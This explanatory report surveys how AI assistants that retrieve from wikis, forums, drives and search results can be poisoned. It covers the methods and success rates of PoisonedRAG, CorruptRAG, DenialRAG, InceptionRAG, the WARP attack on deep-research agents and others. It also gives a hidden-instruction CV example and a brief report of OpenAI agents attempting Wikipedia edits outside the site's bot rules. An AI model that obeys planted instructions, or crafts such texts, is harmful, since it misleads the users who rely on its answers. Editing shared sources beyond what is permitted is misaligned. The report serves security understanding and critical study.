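# Poisoning AI assistants through wikis, shared drives, code repositories and search results

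## What are editable shared sources, and how do AI assistants read them?

Many AI assistants fetch text from public wikis and forums, company drives, code repositories and the open web before they answer. A language model then writes the reply using that text. Other people can edit most of these sources, so a stranger's edit can end up in someone else's answer. On June 7, 2026, for example, the website WKNA49 ran a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story grew out of a joke in a Reddit group, and less than three weeks later DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to searches, was presenting the death as fact.

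The answer cited the WKNA49 article next to an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and fixed the result. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* linked the story to r/poisonai, a group of about 45,000 subscribers who post absurd falsehoods hoping that AI systems will pick them up. The pranksters only had to get their text onto pages that DuckDuckGo's software reads, and neither account suggests that anyone broke into the software itself. *Planted text* is text that someone puts into a source so that assistants will fetch it.

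### From a question to an answer

Most of these assistants use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a system fetches relevant text and gives it to a language model, which answers from it. The body of texts it searches is the *corpus*, and the component that ranks those texts against a question is the *retriever*. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the field, describe roughly this sequence:

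1. The system cuts every document into chunks. If the chunks are too big, the main point gets lost in its surroundings. If they are too small, they break a thought in half.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places the text in a space where passages of similar meaning sit close together.
3. When a question arrives, the same kind of model turns it into a vector too.
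4. The retriever scores the chunks by how close they lie to the question. Often a second model, a re-ranker, then sorts the best candidates more carefully.
5. The system pastes the top *k* chunks into a prompt along with the question, and the language model writes an answer from both.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of a text T for a question Q as S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where the encoders f and g turn the question and the text into vectors. Sim is usually the dot product or the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

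As a toy example with two-number vectors, suppose the question "When does the café open?" becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the café's website has three chunks: opening hours at (0.8, 0.6), the menu at (0, 1) and parking at (1, 0). Their scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so with k = 2 the model receives the hours and the menu but not the parking information. Now suppose a stranger adds a fourth chunk about opening times at (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.00. The model then receives the stranger's chunk and the real hours, and the menu drops out of the top two even though nobody deleted it.

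That formula measures only closeness of meaning, not who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. Real systems can add other signals, and web search engines do.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its file-search tool by default cuts files into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one, so this is about 600 English words). Neighboring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so most sentences appear in two chunks. Each chunk is represented by a vector of 256 numbers. The tool also rewrites the user's question, splits complicated questions into several searches, and combines keyword search with search by meaning. It then passes up to 20 chunks, or as much as 16,000 tokens, to the model. Planted text can therefore get into the prompt even if it ranks twentieth, but it does harm only if it also sways the answer, which it may not.

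### Stored indexes and live search

A company that wants a chatbot to answer from its manuals will usually build the index ahead of time. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) separate this offline phase, in which the system chunks and embeds the documents, from the online phase, in which it answers questions. Refreshing the index adds new knowledge without retraining the model. A planted sentence therefore has no effect until the next refresh, and if someone later deletes it from the original document, the chatbot can still retrieve it until the index is refreshed again.

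Other assistants query a search engine when the user asks a question. The most elaborate of these are *deep-research agents*, which run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, contrast these agents with typical stored indexes, where the operator knows the sources in advance, few people can write to them, and one question triggers one retrieval. A deep-research agent may issue dozens of queries whose wording nobody can predict, and no particular page is guaranteed to appear in the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that this unpredictability often doesn't protect against planted content, because for many topics the searches keep returning the same few Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

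Live search results can also be out of date, because the agent may receive only the snippet shown under each result, and search engines keep their own copies of pages. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* reconstructs how, on August 12, 2026, a vandal edited the Wikipedia biography of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to say he had been assassinated. A volunteer undid the edit after about 41 minutes. Two hours after that, a screenshot of Google's information panel with the false date of death appeared on social media, and the panel was corrected later than Wikipedia was. An older automated system built the panel, not a language model, but an assistant that relies on someone else's copy of a page has the same problem.

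### Data and instructions in one stream

When the model starts writing, its input is a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks. The model writes by predicting each token from all the tokens before it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older security problem. For decades attackers typed commands in the database language SQL into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Programmers eventually learned to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine could never treat the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, or mark the retrieved text as data, but the underlying technology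 still doesn't distinguish instructions from data. David C thinks there is a good chance that this problem will never be fixed as thoroughly as the database one.

Developers label the text a model reads. Special markers show which text comes from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a web browser, and training is supposed to teach the model to use tool text as information and never to obey it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep to these labels internally. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigned to a piece of text. They found that the model could assign text to the user because it was written like a user's message, even when it was marked as coming from a web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the attack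 worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. We would expect this correlation if confusion causes the failures, but the correlation alone can't show that it does.

Planted text can exploit an assistant in two ways, which often get lumped together.

*Knowledge poisoning* means planting false or slanted statements that the model repeats as fact. In a harmless example, Zhang and colleagues invented a Mexican restaurant near Austin and added a one-sentence recommendation of it to the search snippet of a Reddit post. They did this in a test setup, without changing the real page. When asked about Mexican food near Austin, a research agent called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit post.

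*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions that the model obeys even though its user never gave them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks screening software to assess a CV, and the software follows an instruction the applicant hid in the CV to approve them for interview.

If a developer solved the labelling problem completely, so that the model always used retrieved text as information and never obeyed it, the CV trick would stop working. That defence would not stop the model from recommending the invented restaurant, because the user wanted it to use restaurant tips from web pages.

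### Who writes, who reviews and who reads

Editable shared sources come in four main kinds. The entries below describe common arrangements, and individual sites and companies vary a lot.

| Source | Who can write | Who reviews | Whose assistants read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wikis and forums | Almost anyone, usually with a free account | Volunteer editors and moderators, mostly after the text is public | Anyone's, if they search the web |
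| Company drives and internal wikis | Staff and invited guests; sometimes outsiders, through forms and tickets | Often nobody beyond the document's owner | Those of colleagues who have access |
| Code repositories | Maintainers; outsiders through proposed changes, issues and comments | Maintainers check code changes; comments often appear at once | Those of developers who use or work on the code |
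| Search results | Anyone who can publish a web page | Nobody before publication; the search engine decides what ranks | Anyone's, if they search the web |

The rows overlap, since a web search often returns a wiki page or a code repository. The level of review also varies within a row. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told tbreak that volunteers deal with most vandalism within ten minutes. After the Altman edits, they semi-protected the page, so that only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits could change it. A little-noticed article about a board game gets much less attention.

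Bots can also edit some shared sources. Wikipedia allows them if their operators disclose them and its community approves them. Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) reported that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without following those rules, though the edits Wikimedia found on article pages never went public.

Outsiders can add text to many company sources that appear closed. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes attackers who submit a product review or support ticket that the company then feeds into its chatbot's knowledge base. The text can contain instructions that a human reviewer wouldn't notice but the model would still process.

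### How this differs from neighbouring threats

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker controls. The category relevant to shared sources is what NIST calls *resource control*, the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model reads while it is running.

A user who attacks their own chat has a different capability, query access. They type a message designed to get around the model's restrictions, perhaps to obtain content it would normally refuse to produce. The operator can at least inspect that message.

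Poisoning a model's training data changes the model itself. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) reports on a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which just 250 crafted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. But the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the documents and train on them. Stoner, a security writer who got several chatbots to repeat an invented card-game championship in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, chose to attack retrieval because a training attack can take months or years to work. A false Wikipedia sentence planted for retrieval may also end up in the training data of later models if it survives long enough.

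Assistant memory is more like an editable shared source. Some assistants save notes between conversations and retrieve them later, so an attacker who slips a false note into a user's store can affect the answers that user gets in future. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes attacks on agent memory as a form of knowledge poisoning, which makes sense because they work in a similar way. Unlike a false statement in a wiki, though, a false note in a private memory affects only one user.

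Text planted once in a shared source can reach everyone whose question retrieves it. The attacker doesn't need to contact these people or know who they are, and may have planted the text long before they ask. Their questions are ordinary, so a filter that checks only what users type won't detect the attack. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues sorted, 42 cover attacks that begin with material placed in the source before retrieval.

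The attacker's position is still weak in most respects. In Lu and colleagues' set-up, the attacker can add a document but can't delete or change anyone else's, and has no control over the retriever, the model or the user's question. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can post or edit like any member of the public and can run searches to learn which pages tend to come up. On an open wiki, that attacker can rewrite other people's text.

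Much of the research assumes that the attacker has write access. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular deployment would allow it, and Zhang and colleagues think the assumption is often unrealistic for private or carefully curated collections. It is realistic for a Reddit thread, where an ordinary account is enough to post.

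## How does a planted text get retrieved and change the answer?

To work, a planted text must reach the model and influence its answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) states these requirements as two conditions, and much of the later work on knowledge poisoning starts from them.

Suppose an attacker picks a target question Q and a false answer R, and adds a text P to the corpus.

- The *retrieval condition* is P ∈ Top-k(Q). P has to be among the k texts that score highest for similarity to the question.
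- The *generation condition* is LLM(Q, {P}) = R. The model has to give the attacker's answer when P is the only text it reads.

An attacker with M target questions wants to maximize the *attack success rate*, the share of those questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. This rate is (1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, Top-k(Qᵢ)) = Rᵢ], where 1[·] equals 1 if the model's answer to question Qᵢ, given the retrieved texts Top-k(Qᵢ), matches the attacker's chosen answer Rᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

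The generation condition is a simplification, because in actual use the model reads P along with k − 1 other texts, some of which probably contain the right answer. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces the attacker's answer by itself is more likely to produce it alongside other texts. This isn't guaranteed, and much of the later research examines what happens when the model also reads genuine texts.

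### One text doing two jobs

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only copies the question would rank very high but give the model no answer to repeat. A well-written false statement might be able to change the model's answer but never be retrieved, because its wording differs from the question's.

Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two pieces, a bait that resembles the question and a claim that supports the false answer. They had GPT-4 write each claim in about 30 words, checked whether a model gave the false answer after reading it, and tried again if it didn't. This took between one and three attempts on average. The simplest bait reuses the wording of the question. It works without any access to the retriever, which researchers call a *black-box* setting. In a *white-box* setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can tune the bait numerically.

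A toy example shows what the bait does. The question "When did the Elm Street bridge open?" has the vector (1, 0), and every text has a vector of length 1, so a text's cosine similarity to the question is the first number in its vector. Six genuine passages score 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.70. With k = 5, the model receives all but the last.

A false claim about the opening year, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.60 and is not retrieved. The attacker then joins it to a bait at (1, 0). Suppose the joined text points halfway between them, although real encoders don't simply average the two pieces. Adding the vectors gives (1.6, 0.8), which has length √3.2 ≈ 1.79, so the similarity is 1.6 / 1.79 ≈ 0.89. The planted text now ranks second and the passage at 0.76 drops out, so the model receives one false passage and four genuine ones.

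The number of planted texts matters a great deal. If the attacker plants five such texts, four take the places below the 0.92 passage, and the model reads four false passages and one genuine one.

### The 2024 starting point

Zou and colleagues tested the idea on three public question sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA come with text from Wikipedia, and many HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. MS MARCO comes with web pages collected through Bing. From each set they took 100 questions with one short factual answer, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer, and planted five texts per question. The retriever, an open model called Contriever, returned five passages each time. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the black-box version did this:

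| Question set | Genuine texts in corpus | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. A larger corpus didn't prevent it, and it still worked 94% to 100% of the time with 21 million passages from Wikipedia. This makes sense because a planted text competes only with the genuine texts close to the same question, and there are rarely many of those.

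Both conditions mattered, but not equally on every dataset. On Natural Questions, when Zou and colleagues planted only the question, the retriever always returned it, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. When they planted the claims without the question, the retriever returned about half of them and the model gave the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the claims worked just as well without the question as with it, probably because HotpotQA questions contain many names that the claims repeat anyway.

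Of 1,000 non-target questions, 0.3% retrieved a planted text and none of the answers changed. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also means each text affects very few people unless many ask its target question.

In the test that produced the 97%, the attacker planted five texts and the model read five passages. On Natural Questions, 96% of those passages were the attacker's. A model that repeats false evidence when it sees almost nothing else is doing roughly what its developer asked. Zou and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they fixed how many of the five passages were planted. With one planted passage, the success rate was 44% to 54%, depending on the question set. With three it was 78% to 84%, and with five it was at least 99%.

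### From five texts to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that planting five texts per question is costly and easy to detect. They checked 50 Natural Questions items in a system with no planted texts and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, so five planted texts would outnumber them. They also say that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the right answer. That claim is too strong, because their own rerun with a single planted text per question succeeded 52% to 83% of the time in the black-box version.

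In CorruptRAG, the attacker plants one text claiming that the many sources giving the right answer are out of date and that the false answer is the latest information. One variant uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions. With k = 5, the two variants succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. The attacker needs to know the right answer, which is usually easy to look up.

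The attack exploits the model's reliance on retrieved documents, which users want. People connect a model to a corpus largely because its training data is old, and a model that always answered from that data, even when a newer document contradicted it, would not give them current information.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, a method for questions that combine several facts. A language model lists the main entities in the question and how they relate, then writes a passage that covers all of them. A second model checks the passage for gaps, and the first revises it. Genuine passages often cover only part of the question, so one that covers all of it tends to rank higher and have more influence on the answer. Finally, the method adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution to the passage.

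With one planted text per question and k = 5, AuthChain's success rate averaged 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions across six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its texts also read more naturally than PoisonedRAG's, with an average perplexity of 33 compared with 70. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict.

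Attack designers had mostly avoided stating the right answer outright in a planted text, presumably because they feared the model would then give it. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) instead uses a passage of at most 100 words that names the right answer, calls it a common mistake and gives a reason why people make it. The attacker again needs to know the question and the right answer, but nothing about the retriever or the model.

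This attack worked 86% to 94% of the time on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 31% to 44% of the time on GPT-5.5. To find out which part of the passage made it succeed, Zhurekbay and colleagues removed one element at a time and reran the attack on four models. Removing the denial lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points on average. Moving the denial to the last sentence lowered it by 9 to 14 points, so the attack seems to work better when the denial comes early.

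All of these methods need at least one text for every target question. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses each text for several questions. It sorts the questions into groups of similar meaning and roughly equal size, then tunes one text per group so that its vector lies near the middle of the group. The grouping matters because a text halfway between two questions scores lower for both when the questions are less alike. In the two-number toy example, a text halfway between questions at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.95 for each. If the questions are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the halfway text scores only 0.71 for each and may well miss the top five.

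In UniC-RAG, Geng and colleagues used 100 planted texts to attack 500 to 2,000 questions at once, or 5 to 20 questions per text, and report success rates above 90%. But the method needs the retriever's parameters, which an attacker has only if the system uses a published retriever. It also aims at a single response that fits every question, such as a refusal or a link to a malicious website. A false opening date for a bridge would fit only questions about that date. So UniC-RAG is good evidence that one text can be retrieved for many questions, but much weaker evidence that one text can plant a different false fact in each answer.

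### A false claim in pieces

A filter can detect a text that contains the whole false claim. Two groups have tried to prevent this by spreading the claim over several documents.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two planted documents. For example, suppose the question is who won the 2018 football World Cup, and the right answer is France. One document says that Argentina won a different tournament, and the other says that the same team won both. Neither says that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, but a model that reads both can deduce it.

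The setting was harder than PoisonedRAG's, with two planted documents among ten retrieved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 90% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning. The deduction works only if both planted documents are retrieved together, which happened at least 95% of the time with Contriever.

The deduction alone worked only 28% to 66% of the time. The rest of the reported success came from short endings that the attacker adds to each document to make it look authoritative and to push the model to make the link. Some of these endings are closer to instructions than to facts, so the reported success rates partly measure prompt injection. Using the same pair of endings for every question gave 22% to 65%, no better than leaving them out. Nearly all of the gain came from adapting the endings to each question, with up to 25 trial queries to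 the target system. An attacker who can't query that system, or who gets a different model version than its users do, would have to work without this adaptation.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, go further and use five weak documents. Each is a neutral paragraph of about 120 words on the topic of the question, with only 19 to 29 words that favor the false answer. The documents favor it in different ways, for example by stressing details that make it plausible or by treating it as background knowledge. None contains the right answer.

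Pereira and colleagues ran this attack in 108 configurations, combining two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, two models and three arrangements of databases. They then used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the success rate with the others held fixed:

| Change in the set-up | Estimated effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Poisoning two databases instead of one | +11.0 points |
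| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 points |
| Raising k from 2 to 5 | +7.6 points |
| Retrieving through links between documents instead of keywords | −6.4 points |
| Adding a second database | −8.4 points |

Adding a second database helps if it is clean, because more genuine passages then compete with the planted text to be retrieved. If the attacker poisons the second database too, that roughly cancels the benefit. The second database in these tests was a copy of the first, so an independent source might behave differently.

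The evidence that this attack is harder to spot is weaker. Pereira and colleagues measured visibility with their own score, which gives a sentence more points for containing the false answer than for any other feature. They designed the attack to use few such sentences, so it was bound to rate as hard to spot. A human editor or a different detector might judge the paragraphs differently.

### Do stronger models resist?

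Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable, based mainly on a comparison of models of different sizes. On Natural Questions, InceptionRAG succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini-2.0-Flash and 46% on the much smaller Llama-2-7B. The attack only works if the model can connect two documents, so some reasoning ability is clearly necessary.

The attack may not keep getting more effective as models reason more. Gemini and Llama differ in many ways besides reasoning. The attack also succeeded less often on Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, the model in the main comparison that was built to reason at length, than on Gemini-2.0-Flash on all three question sets. A stronger model might also notice that one of the two premises is false.

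Zhurekbay and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models because they ran five single-text attacks on the same eight models, with k = 5. The table shows the success rates for five of those models, averaged over the three question sets. The attack in the last row plants an instruction, so it is indirect prompt injection rather than knowledge poisoning.

| Attack, one text each | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
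|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (plain false claim) | 67% | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| AuthChain (full evidence and authority) | 85% | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| DenialRAG (names and denies the right answer) | 90% | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |
| CorruptRAG (right answer is out of date) | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| Direct instruction | 49% | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues split their models into a cheaper group and a "frontier" group, and all five attacks did worse on the frontier group. DenialRAG fell the most, from 83.5% to 53.2%. The grouping is a little odd, since it puts the older GPT-4o in the frontier group and GPT-5-mini in the cheaper one. The three large OpenAI models in the table did not get steadily harder to fool from one to the next. GPT-5.2 was easier to fool than both GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 with every attack.

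The most worrying number is CorruptRAG's 79% on GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but not a claim that the facts have changed since then. This explanation seems logical to me, though nobody has tested it directly.

 It would mean that questions whose answers do change, such as prices, office-holders and software versions, stay exposed even as models improve.

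So newer models resist some attack designs better, but resistance to one design is weak evidence of resistance to another. None of these studies ran InceptionRAG on GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, the models on which its claim about reasoning most needs testing.

### What the laboratory takes for granted

Attack success rates are safer to compare within one paper than between papers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report 85% to 89% for the rewritten variant of CorruptRAG on GPT-4o. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran the same variant on a model of the same name, with the same three question sets and k = 5, and got 36% to 57%. One difference is that they kept only questions the clean system had answered correctly, which removes the easiest targets. Prompts and model versions may also have differed.

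The attacker in these experiments usually knows the target question word for word, but the attack doesn't depend heavily on the exact wording. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the texts, success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reworded theirs, the retriever still returned both planted documents almost every time. The attacker still has to guess a topic that someone will ask about.

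Most of the experiments search once and retrieve five passages (k = 5), whereas OpenAI's file search can pass 20 chunks to the model. Retrieving more passages dilutes a plain false claim. With k = 50 and five planted texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that the planted texts were a tenth of what the model read. Dilution has less effect on planted texts that include arguments against the competing passages. CorruptRAG succeeded about as often at k = 30 as at k = 5, and DenialRAG still reached 83% and 93% on two small models at k = 20. Zhurekbay and colleagues placed the planted passage in the prompt by hand for that test, so it covers only the generation condition. Searching repeatedly seems to help the defender more than retrieving more passages does. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, PoisonedRAG's success rate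 dropped to between 52% and 72%.

These studies use questions with one short answer and mostly count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output. An assistant that wrote "one source gives 1931, but the bridge opened in 1928" would count as fooled. Zou and colleagues found a case where GPT-4 said the false answer was true only "in an alternate universe" and then gave the right one. When they checked the answers by reading them, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. This overcounting could be greater for newer assistants that write long answers and discuss conflicting sources. It is also unclear how the results apply to open questions, such as which laptop to buy, where an attacker may only need the assistant to mention a product.

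Benchmark questions may also make the attacks look weaker than they are. Most concern facts that appear in Wikipedia or on the web, so the corpus usually contains the right answer and the model has often learned it in training. If the question is about a small company or a new restaurant, the planted claim may not have to compete with a correct answer in either place.

The biggest assumption is that the attacker has guaranteed write access. In all of these experiments, the researchers put the planted text into the corpus themselves, as a separate entry. Zou and colleagues defend this by citing an estimate that an attacker could edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but the estimate comes from research on poisoning training data. On a real wiki, an editor may remove the text before any system copies it. If the text survives, the system may put it in a chunk with the surrounding sentences,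 which changes its vector and perhaps its rank. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov drop the assumption in their study of deep-research agents.

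## Can one edit to a public wiki or forum steer many people's research reports?

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech designed an attack called Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), which targets pages that research agents already read. The attacker adds a sentence to a busy Reddit thread or Wikipedia article on a topic rather than planting a new document. In simulations, altering one page per topic put an invented product or business into 22% to 37% of the agents' reports.

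### The same pages for different questions

Because a deep-research agent's search queries vary, one edit can affect many people's reports only if the searches keep returning the same page. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues define the *recurrence* of a page u for an agent A as

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)], summed over every question q in Q.

Recurrence is the share of questions on one topic for which the agent retrieves a given page. Q is the set of questions, |Q| is its size, and R_A(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. 1[·] equals 1 if the page is in R_A(q) and 0 otherwise. If five people ask about brunch in Detroit in different words, and the agent retrieves the same Reddit thread for three of them, the thread's recurrence is 3/5 = 0.6. A page with high recurrence can still have no effect, because the agent may rank it low or cut off the part that matters.

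Zhang and colleagues picked topics where people often rely on forums and where somebody could profit from changing the answer. They had GPT-5.1 reword each starting question ten times, then randomly drew 11 topics with 176 questions in total. The topics include canceling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, buying cryptocurrency, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. Because these topics suit the attack, the results don't represent web searches in general.

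They ran the questions through three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three searched Google through the same commercial service and used GPT-4o-mini to write. The table shows how much of what the agents retrieved was user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages where ordinary account holders can add text.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
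| Share of those pages that were UGC | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| UGC pages retrieved for at least two questions on a topic | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Most questions on one topic that led to the same UGC page | 13 | 16 | 11 |

Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-generated pages. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up more than once. Canceling Xfinity had the most, with 48 such pages in STORM. Weight-loss supplements had one in STORM and none in the other two agents, perhaps because health authorities' websites fill those search results.

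A page counts as recurrent if it is retrieved for just two questions, which is a low threshold. The Xfinity topic has 33 questions, so a page there could qualify with a recurrence of 0.06. The bottom row of the table is better evidence. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1.

But a stranger can only comment on that video, not edit its title or description, and the agents don't always receive the comments. The UGC figures therefore include pages that an attacker could barely influence. They also leave out some pages that an attacker could use, because Zhang and colleagues counted only eight large platforms. For example, the agents repeatedly cited Xfinity's own customer forum, which wasn't one of the eight.

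Of the 54 UGC pages that recurred in Co-STORM, 37 also recurred in STORM. An attacker who studies one agent can therefore learn which pages may recur in another, at least when both use the same search service.

### Thirteen words in a search snippet

Zhang and colleagues didn't want to put spam on the live web, so they wrote software called GEOSTORM that sits between the agent and the search service. It adds the planted text to the search results the agent receives, but only if those results include the target page.

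For each topic, GEOSTORM targeted the page of user-generated content that the agent had retrieved most often in normal runs. GPT-4o-mini invented a product or business, wrote a promotional paragraph for it and cut that down to about 13 words. GEOSTORM then attached those words to the page's search snippet, which was usually about 25 words long.

The *exposure rate* is the share of runs in which the assistant receives the planted text. The *conditional mention rate* is the share of those runs in which the answer names what the attacker promotes. The invented names never appeared in a report without exposure, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all runs that mention the name. For Co-STORM, that is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307.

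| One page targeted | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Conditional mention rate | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mentions across all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues don't distinguish between the last two rows. They give 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cite the planted text, but those numbers are the conditional mention rates. Anyone who reads them as the share of all reports will overestimate the attack's success by a third to three quarters, depending on the agent.

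Even the bottom row probably leaves out some questions. There were 176 questions, but Co-STORM's percentages are consistent with 39 mentions in 127 runs, and STORM's with 53 mentions in 143 runs. The missing runs are most likely from topics that had no suitable page to target. Over all 176 questions, the same counts would give 22% for Co-STORM and 30% for STORM.

The agents' designs explain some of the differences between them. Co-STORM has several AI agents discuss the topic, and in these tests it took in the planted snippet every time a search returned it. OmniThink keeps only the three chunks most similar to each section of its report, which screened out some of the planted text.

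The topic also mattered. When the planted text reached Co-STORM, the system mentioned the invented brunch spot 89% of the time and the invented cryptocurrency 30% of the time. STORM never mentioned the cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more skeptical of an unknown coin than of an unknown roadside-assistance company.

These topic-level numbers are noisy because most topics had only 11 questions. In the main test, Co-STORM mentioned the invented Xfinity cancellation service in 41% of exposed runs. In a separate test on the same topic, with text of about the same length, the figure was 72%.

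That separate test varied the length of the planted text. With about eight words, the agents usually cited the page but mentioned the service in only 15% to 43% of exposed runs. With about 21 words, Co-STORM mentioned it every time, STORM 89% of the time, and OmniThink 50% of the time. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, suggested in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a short text can be especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the question. This fits how the team made the planted text, since GPT-4o-mini was given most of the topic's questions when it wrote the text. But the test varied only length, so it doesn't show that resemblance was the cause.

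Planting text on more pages usually made the attack more effective. With three pages per topic, the invented name appeared in 33% to 46% of all runs. Targeting a whole subreddit (a Reddit community) raised OmniThink's exposure rate to 86%, but its conditional mention rate fell to 23%, so the attack did slightly worse overall than with a single page.

### Full threads and supplement questions

The snippet test assumes that the planted sentence appears in the snippet. Google chooses the snippet's text and may never pick a comment near the bottom of a long thread. This matters for all three agents because Reddit blocks them from loading full pages, so they see only the snippet. Zhang and colleagues put the planted text last and call this a conservative choice. That is fair for a long page, but an agent will normally read all of a 40-word snippet.

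They also ran a version without this assumption, adding roughly 130 words to the end of full archived Reddit threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long. The agents then had to find and use that text among everything else they retrieved. The table compares this version with the snippet test that also targeted three pages.

| Three pages targeted | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
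| Conditional mention rate, snippets | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Conditional mention rate, full threads | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Mentions across all runs, snippets | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Mentions across all runs, full threads | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the words the agents retrieved, yet the conditional mention rate fell by just 9 to 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents not checking whether individual passages within a page are trustworthy, so they take in a stranger's comment along with the rest of the thread.

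The type of question probably matters too. The model can add an invented restaurant to a list of good ones without contradicting any of its other sources, whereas a false opening date for a bridge has to displace the true one.

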